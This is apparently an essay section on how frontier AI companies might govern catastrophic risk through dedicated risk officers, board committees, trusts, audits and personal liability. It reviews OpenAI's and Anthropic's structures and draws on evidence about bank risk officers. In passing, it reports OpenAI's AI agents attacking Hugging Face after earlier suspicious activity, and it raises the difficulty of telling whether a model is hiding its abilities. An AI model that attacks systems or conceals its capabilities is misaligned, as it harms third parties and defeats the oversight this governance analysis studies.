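Directors can also meet the officer without managers present. The company should schedule such a session after every regular board meeting. If the officer has to ask for one, the chief executive will know from the request alone that something is wrong, and a nervous officer may not ask.

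Dismissing a chief executive is harder than a board's formal powers suggest. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. As Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety, so the episode didn't test whether a board would stop a dangerous project. But it suggests that directors who can't explain a dismissal to staff and investors may have to reverse it. A dedicated officer's written warnings might give them the explanation they need.

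### A committee, a single director or an outside trust

A full board meets too rarely to supervise the officer closely, so most boards would delegate the work. A risk committee has several directors who can question managers, demand documents and learn the subject over time. But its members are part-time, and it may take days to convene them.

A single director responsible for risk can take the officer's call outside working hours. But that director can't bind the rest of the board, and the other directors may stop thinking about catastrophic risk because a colleague is dealing with it. Nobody is there to notice if the director becomes too friendly with the chief executive, either.

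An outside trust is a separate body whose trustees own no shares in the company and choose some of its directors. This protects against a board that represents only investors. But trustees see less of the company than directors do, and a trust that can act only by replacing directors will be too slow if a launch is ten days away.

A frontier AI company probably needs a committee whose chair serves as the officer's emergency contact. A trust can't do this committee's work, though it can help keep the right people on it.

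### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI's commercial company. It owns only 26% of the shares but can appoint and remove every director. In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) over this restructuring places the Safety and Security Committee in the nonprofit. The committee has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require safeguards or halt a release even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds, which is more power than most bank risk committees have over a product launch. On these matters the commercial board may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

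The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the commercial company, but he can attend all of its board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) notes that OpenAI had named four members: Kolter, the retired general Paul Nakasone, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

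Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, joined them in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He described the figures as subjective beliefs and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. His appointment gives the committee a member who can follow a technical argument and takes the worst outcomes seriously. However, he has only one vote on the committee and is a non-voting observer on the commercial board.

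Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, quotes Kolter's court testimony that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested" a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data had caused delays on many other occasions. Kolter also testified that nobody had pushed back. It isn't public which models were delayed or for how long.

The committee's main weakness is probably its dependence on other people for information. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any dedicated staff to help it oversee the company, although the agreement obliges the company to supply what the nonprofit reasonably needs. OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation on 27 June 2026, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. Outsiders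 don't know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs, and directors can't use their right to halt work if they don't know that anything is wrong. An officer with a duty to report such signs, and a small staff to look for them, would give the committee much of the information it lacks.

Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the commercial board. The agreement required that within a year a second director, besides Kolter, serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano's appointment appears to meet that condition. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

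### Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors. Anthropic says the five trustees have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and that the trust's arrangements are meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. Recent additions include Ben Bernanke, former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, whose appointment The Harvard Crimson reported in *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026).

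Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. Under its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, a company owned by the seven co-founders receives a single share of a new class, Class F, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters but no claim on profits. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains how the final prospectus divides control of the seven board seats.

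| Who holds the shares | Share of the general vote | Directors they can elect |
|---|---|---|
| The founders' company (Class F) | 50.1% | 3 |
| Ordinary shareholders, including the public (Class A) | 49.9% | None without the founders |
| Amazon, Google and other strategic partners (Class N) | None | None |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | None | 4, one of whom needs an additional approval |

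Ordinary shareholders therefore can't remove a director for being too cautious, even if they all vote the same way. This protects an officer from angry investors, but not from the founders, when the officer delays a profitable model.

Jared Kaplan, who became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, is a co-founder and so belongs to the group that elects three of the directors who oversee his work. The group also includes Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the chair of the board. A board will find it hard to supervise a co-founder in this post, so oversight depends heavily on the four directors whom the trust elects.

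Those four have a majority only when the trust has filled all its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the blogger loops, reported on 7 October that one seat was vacant, leaving three directors on each side, and that the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie. Under those rules, which predate the listing, management could gain control for months if the search for a director is slow.

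The trust has to act through the board. If it thought the chief executive was ignoring the officer, it could replace the four directors it appoints, and their replacements could then dismiss the chief executive. That threat is serious over a year, but the process is too slow to influence a decision made within a fortnight. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Anthropic's safety policy leaves that decision mainly to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

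The trust's independence also has limits. The founders helped to select the first trustees, and trustees now choose their successors for one-year terms that can be renewed indefinitely. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". If that is right, the trustees may be better at spotting a conflict of interest than at judging whether a test for dangerous capabilities was too easy, and they would need the officer's advice as much as the directors do.

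### How internal audit would check the officer

A board that relies on one officer for its view of catastrophic risk needs a way to tell whether that officer is doing the job well. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that internal auditors could identify ineffective risk practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the company's level of risk, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. That contact point is particularly useful when an employee's complaint is about the officer.

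If an officer approved 12 releases last year, the auditors could choose four of them, including the one with the tightest deadline, and ask for the records. They would check whether the officer signed before or after the test results arrived, whether the officer saw the raw results or only a summary, and whether each objection reached the board in its original wording. They could also take ten scenarios from the risk register and ask the named risk owners what they are doing about them. If three owners don't know they are on the list, the register has little practical effect.

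The December 2025 paper *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* distinguishes three kinds of audit. Model audits examine the models themselves, system audits examine what surrounds them, such as access controls and monitoring, and governance audits examine who decides what and how concerns reach senior leaders. Governance audits are the cheapest and cause the least delay, and they stay valid longest because decision rights change slowly. Model audits need scarce specialists and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards.

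Most checks on the officer would be governance audits. But an officer can follow every procedure and still accept a worthless test, so the auditors should occasionally have someone repeat a test. This work would suit the paper's co-sourced option, in which a permanent in-house head of audit brings in outside specialists when needed and controls how much sensitive information each one sees.

Annual audits would also lag behind model releases. The paper cites a figure of one major release roughly every 110 days, so three more models would typically go on sale between visits. Auditors could review the overall process annually and individual approvals within a few weeks of each release.

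Schuett accepts that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors can recognise bad practice. Studies have linked internal audit to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and higher profits, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. Catching a false invoice is also very different from judging whether a model is hiding its abilities. Auditors can more easily establish that the officer ignored a failed test than that the officer was wrong about a risk nobody has measured.

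### The UK's Senior Managers Regime

If the auditors find that an officer ignored a failed test, the board can dismiss the officer. British banking law adds a personal penalty. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, a bank needs regulators' approval before it appoints a chief risk officer, chief executive, head of internal audit or risk committee chair. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, so that after a failure none of them can claim that a colleague was responsible.

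When a bank breaks a rule, regulators can fine the senior manager responsible for that area if they can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. When TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many of them lost access to their accounts. The regulator found that Abarca had not done enough to make sure the bank's main supplier was ready.

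Under a similar law for AI, regulators could examine whether the head of research had made sure that a model's safeguards were ready, and whether the officer had checked. The law would cover the people responsible for the risk as well as the person who monitors it. But much of AI safety still lacks the detailed rules that banking regulators use to define a breach.

### Directors' duty to oversee central risks

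In the United States, shareholders can sue directors who breach their duty to oversee the company. The duty takes its name from *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware court decision, and applies to companies incorporated in that state, including Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith attempt to set up a system for reporting important risks to the board, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignore its warnings.

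Plaintiffs seldom win, because they must show bad faith rather than carelessness. Delaware's courts have been more receptive when the risk was central to the business. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it, and managers' reports of contamination had not reached the directors. The courts later applied similar reasoning to Boeing's board. A judge could reasonably treat catastrophic misuse as equally central to a frontier AI company.

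A 2023 ruling about McDonald's extended the duty of oversight to executives, generally within their own areas. A dedicated officer at a Delaware company would therefore have a legal duty to gather information about catastrophic risk and report serious warning signs upwards.

Appointing an officer helps directors show that they have a reporting system. It also makes warnings harder to ignore, since a director who has received a written objection can't later claim not to have known about it. Some directors may therefore prefer to hear bad news by phone, so the company should require the officer to put serious warnings in writing.

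*Caremark* gives the public limited protection. Judges apply it most readily when a company has broken the law. In 2009, a Delaware court refused to let shareholders pursue Citigroup's directors for failing to foresee losses on risky mortgages. Releasing a dangerous but legal model might also count as an ordinary business risk. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company and not to the people it harmed.

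### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, turns some safety promises into legal duties. Large frontier AI developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework has to describe the company's internal governance practices, but the law doesn't require a chief risk officer or a board committee, so a company with weak governance could comply by describing it accurately.

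The law gives more direct help to the people who do the work. It forbids retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. This protection probably covers a dedicated officer. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and tell their officers and directors about the reports at least every quarter.

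The company pays the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The fine is trivial at that scale, though a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules might drive customers away.

Making a published framework binding gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of OpenAI, considers it a weaker version of the company's existing Preparedness Framework. For example, the older document commits OpenAI to working with third parties on evaluations, while the new one says the company "may solicit and obtain input". An officer who helps draft such a document will face the same incentive to weaken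 its commitments.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's. Neither state requires developers to have a senior executive whose main job is catastrophic risk.

### Does personal liability make officers careful or defensive?

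An officer who could be held personally liable for a disaster has a reason to check the test results carefully. If the chief executive keeps pressing for a signature, the officer can also refuse by citing the risk of losing their home. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, most of the firms surveyed thought that the Senior Managers Regime had improved behaviour. Firms may be reluctant to tell their regulator otherwise, so this is weak evidence that banks became safer.

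Fear of personal liability can also make an officer worse at the job. Suppose an officer earns $1 million a year and sees a 2% annual chance of having to pay $20 million after an honest mistake. The expected loss is $400,000 a year, and having to pay the full amount even once would ruin most people. A good candidate might take a research job instead. An officer who took the job might refuse every difficult project, or send the board so many warnings that one of them was bound to be right. The company could buy insurance, which would help with recruitment but remove much of the officer's reason to be careful.

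Liability after the event also works poorly for the largest harms, because an officer could pay for even less of the damage than the company could. Penalties therefore have to apply to conduct that regulators or auditors can detect before a catastrophe.

Two American cases suggest which conduct security chiefs should be personally liable for. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation by concealing a data breach. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued Timothy Brown, of the software company SolarWinds, mainly over how the company had described its security. A judge dismissed most of that case in 2024, and the regulator dropped the rest a year later. An honest security chief can easily avoid hiding a breach, but can't be sure that every public description of the company's defences will look accurate after one.

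An officer for existential risk should be personally liable for falsifying a report, hiding a failed test or knowingly failing to pass on a serious warning. For an honest misjudgement about an uncertain risk, the officer should face nothing worse than dismissal. The chief executive and the head of research should face at least the same liability as the officer, because otherwise they could take risks and leave the officer to be blamed. The company should also pay for a lawyer who advises the officer alone, since its own lawyers may be acting against the officer when the officer most needs advice.

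## Which AI companies have tried such posts

Few AI companies have appointed a chief-level officer for existential or long-term technological risk. The most detailed comparison of companies is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation.

### What the companies' policies promise

SaferAI's researchers read the frontier safety frameworks of 12 companies and scored each against 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework that doesn't mention a practice scores 0% for it. Limited detail scores 25%, substantial detail with minor gaps scores 75%, and an exemplary commitment scores 100%. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher gave the first scores for governance, and two others checked that the scoring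 was consistent between companies.

One criterion is whether the company has an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Microsoft, the Canadian developer Cohere and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 scored 25% each. The other eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored 0%. The median was 0% and the average was 12.5%, half of it due to Anthropic.

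Lack of know-how doesn't seem to be the obstacle. SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. For governance, that score was 75%, against a median of 20%, the widest gap in the study. SaferAI suggests the gap is widest there because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risks don't exist yet.

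The study scores companies' documents, and their practice may be better or worse. OpenAI scored 0% for an executive risk officer in the month it advertised for a head of preparedness, a job its framework evidently didn't describe. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them.

A high score also doesn't mean that the post is well designed. SaferAI couldn't tell from Anthropic's policy whether the company's officer makes decisions about risky work or challenges the people who do. That question is serious because the officer is also the chief science officer. SaferAI also discloses that it helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall.

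Some of the scores are already out of date. SaferAI assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, but kept the officer's post. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023.

OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* would probably have scored slightly above zero, because it lists the head of preparedness and the head of safety systems among the people who may propose changes to it. But its section on who is responsible for managing risk names two companies (OpenAI OpCo in the United States and OpenAI Ireland in the European Union) and the Irish company's board, rather than an executive. Within about three months, the head of preparedness had left the post and OpenAI had not announced a successor.

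### OpenAI's heads of preparedness

OpenAI has come closest to having a dedicated officer, because for parts of the past three years it has employed someone whose main job was catastrophic risk. It set up its Preparedness team in late 2023 to track and reduce such risks from its models. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, was the team's first head.

In July 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry to research on AI reasoning without announcing it publicly, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, while Tejal Patwardhan ran the team day to day. An unnamed former senior employee told the newsletter that, for a time, nobody in a safety job at OpenAI except Mądry had been "empowered at all". If this one person's view is right, the authority belonged to Mądry more than to the post, and a successor would have had to earn it.

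Candela stepped down around March 2025 and joined a team that applies AI to healthcare, where he chose the title "intern". OpenAI left the post empty for about ten months. It spread the work across several teams and put governance under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. OpenAI planned to rotate the group's leaders every year, which it said would combine continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives". One drawback of rotation is that a chair who recommends accepting a long-term risk will usually have handed over the role before anyone knows whether that was wise.

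According to Obsolete, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the same month without a safety report. OpenAI replied that its practices were still rigorous and that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The vacancy had begun by then, so OpenAI had no head of preparedness to confirm or dispute either claim.

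In December 2025 OpenAI tried again with a job advertisement, *Head of Preparedness*, which offered a base salary of $555,000 plus equity. Quartz asked whether this was a sign of a maturing industry or of "an industry hiring someone to stand closer to the blast radius". Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI was then facing several wrongful-death lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged users' delusions, but the advertised job was mainly about new capabilities that could cause severe harm on a larger scale.

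OpenAI's post paid well, but its design had weaknesses. The company wanted a "directly responsible leader" to build and coordinate threat models (accounts of how someone might do harm with a model), safeguards and tests of dangerous capabilities. This mixes the first and second lines of the three lines model. Someone who has spent six months building a safeguard is badly placed to tell the chief executive that it doesn't work.

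The post was also in the Safety Systems department, so its holder presumably reported to the department's head. The CRO of a large bank is much more senior than that. Because OpenAI was expected to go public, the equity gave the holder a personal stake in launches happening on time.

Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, got the job in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, Sam Altman announced the appointment, called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate" and planned to work with Scandinaro on changes across the company. An officer with such backing can do a lot from a junior position, as long as the backing lasts. Scandinaro wrote publicly of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and of having little time. OpenAI had recently given a new coding model a "high" risk rating for cybersecurity.

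### Safety and research under one executive

The next reorganisation came five months later. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in July that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke was leaving after two years as head of safety systems, and Saachi Jain took over while OpenAI looked for a permanent replacement. It was the second time in less than two years that the company had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

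One OpenAI executive can now fix a safety problem quickly, but can also settle conflicts between safety and research without anyone else hearing of them. This arrangement fits poorly with Measure 8.1 of the EU Code of Practice, which separates monitoring from research. OpenAI could meet the Measure by giving the monitoring to someone else, such as the chief compliance officer mentioned in its May framework. An officer from outside research would need technical staff to do the job properly.

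### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models had attacked Hugging Face. The newspaper reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate areas, such as biological risk and cyberattacks, and that OpenAI called the change part of a "streamlining process" before it sold shares to the public. According to O'Brien's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team*, Jan Leike, a former leader of safety research who resigned in 2024, told the newspaper that the company was neglecting safety for "shiny products". Another source described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among staff.

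OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). The company said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Engadget, which had first repeated the newspaper's account, apologised for inaccurate information in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and wrote that Scandinaro's departure from the top post was the only change to the team.

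OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of the restructuring that more capable models needed "more robust" safeguards and that the new structure would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. This is a common argument for keeping safety staff close to the work, and it is a strong one when applied to the engineers who build safeguards.

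Some minor evidence supports the denial. OpenAI's job page for *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* is still online after the reported disbanding and describes a Preparedness team "dedicated to addressing these critical risks". But companies often forget to update job pages, and the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate risks, and Constantin notes that this part isn't in dispute. They differ on whether those leaders still form one team. What happened to Scandinaro's post matters more here, and there is little disagreement about it. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on AI that improves itself. Another OpenAI job page, *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, places that subject within the Preparedness team's work, so Scandinaro seems to have gone from leading the whole programme to working on one part of it. The post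 was left empty and its duties moved up to Jain, and OpenAI's statement named no new head of preparedness.

Jain therefore has to connect the separate areas alongside a wider job. Under Heidecke, the head of safety systems also covered model alignment (making models behave as intended) and the reward systems used in training. Suppose a new model is fairly good at both biology and hacking. The leader for biology finds that the model can't supply some restricted data that an attacker would need, and the leader for cybersecurity finds that it can't break into a bank. Each could reasonably pass the model without asking whether it could break into a poorly protected laboratory and take the data. A head of preparedness would have had more time to check for such combined risks.

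Jain does have influence. In September, Jain publicly explained why OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, and a head of preparedness one level lower might not have been able to get the release delayed. By moving the work up a level, OpenAI may have given it more authority but less attention.

Criticism from inside OpenAI continued when David Robinson, who led transparency work on its safety team, resigned and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, October 2026). Robinson called OpenAI's culture "broken", and the company replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...*, 2026).

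OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 support its reply, at least for the weeks after an incident. Robinson saw the company's safety reporting first-hand, so the criticism deserves weight, but people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff. A company can also be good at stopping once something has visibly gone wrong but poor at noticing early warnings.

### The nearest posts at other companies

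Outside OpenAI and Anthropic, the closest equivalent to a dedicated officer, if there is one, is usually a head of responsible AI. The table lists the arrangements in the frameworks that SaferAI scored in 2025, with later information for OpenAI and Anthropic. Other companies may have changed theirs since.

| Company | Nearest post | Reporting line | Does the holder also run research or product? | SaferAI score |
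|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Decides with the chief executive, then informs the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Probably, as chief science officer | 75% |
| OpenAI | Head of safety systems | Vice-president of research and safety | Leads safety research, under an executive responsible for research and safety | 0% |
| Microsoft | Chief Responsible AI Officer | Unclear | Unclear | 25% |
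| G42 | Chief Responsible AI Officer | Unclear, but sits on a committee that receives test results | Unclear | 25% |
| Cohere | Chief scientist | Chief executive, who delegates authority over risk | Almost certainly research | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | No officer identified | None identified | Not applicable | 0% |
| Meta | No officer, but a leadership team has a role | None identified | Not applicable | 0% |
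| xAI | No officer, but some risk owners | No clear procedure for reporting to the board | Risk owners normally do | 0% |

In the two companies with the most developed posts, the work is closely tied to research. Anthropic's officer is a senior scientist, and OpenAI's head of safety systems works for an executive responsible for delivering research. This is probably because researchers are the people who understand frontier models, so a company that wants a credible officer looks among them. As a result, neither company has clearly achieved the separation between oversight and the work being overseen that is standard for a CRO at a large bank.

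G42 has gone further towards that separation, though with a committee instead of one powerful officer. Its Frontier AI Governance Board consists of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. Judging by their titles, none of the four runs research or sells products. The company promises to send this committee and its top executives reports on its capability tests at least every six months. SaferAI gave the committee 90%, the best score by far for a management risk committee. G42's framework doesn't show whether the committee's members would refuse a model that the rest of the company wanted.

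Microsoft is clearer about who owns risks than about who challenges the owners. It scored 75% for delegating authority over risk to designated senior executives, but SaferAI found the duties of its Chief Responsible AI Officer poorly defined. An outsider can't tell from the framework whether that officer would settle a disagreement between two executives about a model, advise on it or only hear about it afterwards.

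Amazon has no such officer either. When a model crosses a critical threshold, a report goes to the senior vice-president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The last two work outside model development, so the team that built the model can't easily keep the news to itself. But all three have other full-time jobs, and there is a risk that none of them will act on the report.

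Google DeepMind's gap is perhaps the most striking, because it develops some of the world's most capable models. Its framework refers to governance reviews without identifying who carries them out, and it scored 12% for governance overall. Google may well have senior people who do this work every day, and an employee worried about catastrophic risk would probably know whom to ask, but a regulator or a member of the public couldn't find out from the framework.

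### How long the posts last

OpenAI has created and redrawn more of these posts than any other company in the comparison.

| Post at OpenAI | Holder | Approximate period | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of preparedness | Aleksander Mądry | Late 2023 to July 2024 | Moved to research on AI reasoning |
| Head of preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to March 2025 | Moved to healthcare, and the post stood empty for ten months |
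| Head of preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | February to July 2026 | Moved to work on self-improving AI, with no successor named in August |
| Head of safety systems | Johannes Heidecke | 2024 to July 2026 | Left, and Saachi Jain took over |
| Senior adviser for AGI readiness | Miles Brundage | Until October 2024 | Left, and OpenAI broke up the team |
| Head of mission alignment | Joshua Achiam | September 2024 to February 2026 | Became chief futurist, and OpenAI broke up the team |

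The three heads of preparedness lasted seven or eight months on average, long enough for about two major model releases. None held the post long enough to finish a safeguard that takes 18 months to build. If nobody has held the job since August, it has been empty for about 14 of the 36 months since the end of 2023.

Senior people in other parts of OpenAI also leave quickly. According to CTech, Brad Lightcap, a former chief operating officer, has left, and Fidji Simo, who ran the applications business, has become a consultant. So the short tenures of safety staff are weak evidence that OpenAI singles them out. Short tenures matter more in this job because a doubt about a model may be known only to the person who leaves, whereas a sales target remains after the head of sales has gone.

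Some of the changes also made sense. A company that had one vague worry about dangerous models in 2023 has specific problems with hacking and biology in 2026, and specialists may handle those better than a generalist. But OpenAI could make the changes too easily. It announced neither Mądry's move nor Candela's at the time, and it confirmed the new structure in August only after the Financial Times reported it. A bank that follows the Basel guidelines couldn't lose its CRO so quietly.

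An officer can keep the title while the resources for the work quietly shrink. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, never received the computing power the company had promised it, according to Fortune reporting cited by Obsolete. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, the month both its leaders left.

Anthropic's post has been more stable, with only two known holders since 2023. One likely reason is that both were co-founders, who tend to stay. Another is that Anthropic's procedure for approving a Risk Report requires the officer's decision, so the company could not follow its own policy if the post were empty. OpenAI's procedure goes from the Safety Advisory Group to the company's leadership, so it could still formally operate during the ten months without a head of preparedness.

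A company that wants the post to last could therefore require the officer's signature for every major release and require the board to name an acting officer whenever the post is vacant. These rules would protect the post's existence more than its powers. Anthropic, for example, still has its officer, although it has dropped the promise to pause that the post was originally meant to carry out.

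## Whether chief risk officers made banks safer

AI companies have had posts like these for only about three years, which is too short a time to show whether the posts reduce harm. Banks have had chief risk officers since the 1990s, and researchers have compared banks with and without one. Banks with powerful, well-paid risk officers did better in the 2008 financial crisis than others. But merely having a risk officer seems to have made little difference, and one study links the post to more risk-taking.

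### Why banks are the best place to look

Banks created the post of chief risk officer (CRO) at different times. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) found that 40% of large American bank holding companies (companies that own banks) had a CRO or equivalent in 1994, and that all of them did by 2008. Researchers can therefore compare how a bank changed after appointing a CRO with how banks that hadn't yet appointed one changed over the same years.

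Banks' losses are also easy to measure. American bank holding companies regularly report how many of their loans have gone bad, and a listed bank's share price shows how worried investors are on each trading day.

Most banks chose whether to have a CRO, which makes it hard to tell whether the officers made banks safer. A cautious bank might appoint one and also lend carefully, and the officer would then get credit for the bank's caution. Or a bank might appoint a CRO because it is about to start a risky new business, and the officer would then seem to have caused the risk.

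### Stronger risk controls and smaller losses

Ellul and Yerramilli measured how powerful each bank's risk officer was, as well as whether it had one. They studied 72 listed bank holding companies, which held 78% of American banking assets in 2007, and built an index of the strength of each company's risk controls from six facts:

- whether the company had a CRO or equivalent;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
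- whether they were among the five highest-paid executives;
- how their pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether the board committee that oversaw risk had an independent director with experience in finance;
- whether that committee met more often than average.

The main measure of danger was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. The average bank's tail risk was 4.7%.

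Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk in the next, even when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank only with itself at other times.

The link was strong. An earlier version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) estimated that a one standard deviation rise in the index went with a 0.62 standard deviation fall in tail risk. That version covered 74 banks from 2000 to 2008 and defined tail risk slightly differently. If both measures followed a bell curve, a bank that moved from average controls to about the top sixth would move from average tail risk to about the safest 27%.

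The index has some weaknesses. Listed companies have to disclose pay only for their five highest-paid executives, and the CRO was among them in only about a fifth of cases, so Ellul and Yerramilli had to estimate CRO pay in the rest. They also counted some executives with other titles as CROs. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, point out that a chief credit officer or chief compliance officer could qualify, which helps to explain why every bank had a "CRO" by 2008.

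It is harder to know whether strong controls caused the lower losses. Ellul and Yerramilli looked at what banks did after Russia's financial crisis of 1998, which hurt many of them badly. Banks with high tail risk in 1998 had weaker controls than other banks over the following decade, and improved them no faster. This suggests that the worst-hit banks didn't learn from their losses, and that some banks have a reckless culture that produces both weak controls and large losses. Promoting the risk officer might not be enough to make such a bank safer. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further statistical tests that changes in banks' appetite for risk couldn't explain the whole link between controls and losses, but they accept that the effects of controls and risk appetite are very difficult to separate.

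They also cite a study of mortgage lenders by Keys and colleagues, which found that borrowers defaulted less often on loans from companies whose risk managers received a larger share of the top five executives' total pay. Pay may be a fair measure of how closely colleagues listen to an executive who says no, though a careful lender would presumably also pay its risk manager well.

### Officers who reported to the board

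Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, tested whether a bank's performance was related to whom its chief risk officer reported to. They recorded how 372 North American banks organised risk management in 2006, then compared the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008 and their return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' capital).

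Banks whose CRO reported to the board did significantly better on both measures, while those whose CRO reported to the chief executive did significantly worse than the others. Aebi and colleagues attribute this to a conflict of interest, because a chief executive who wants growth has a reason to play down the CRO's warnings. Most other arrangements they tested made no clear difference, including a seat for the CRO on the executive board and a separate risk committee.

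Banks with more independent directors also did no better in the crisis, and on some tests did worse. Independent directors may therefore do little to prevent large losses if they hear about risk only from the chief executive. This supports giving a dedicated officer direct access to the board, as the Basel guidelines do for CROs.

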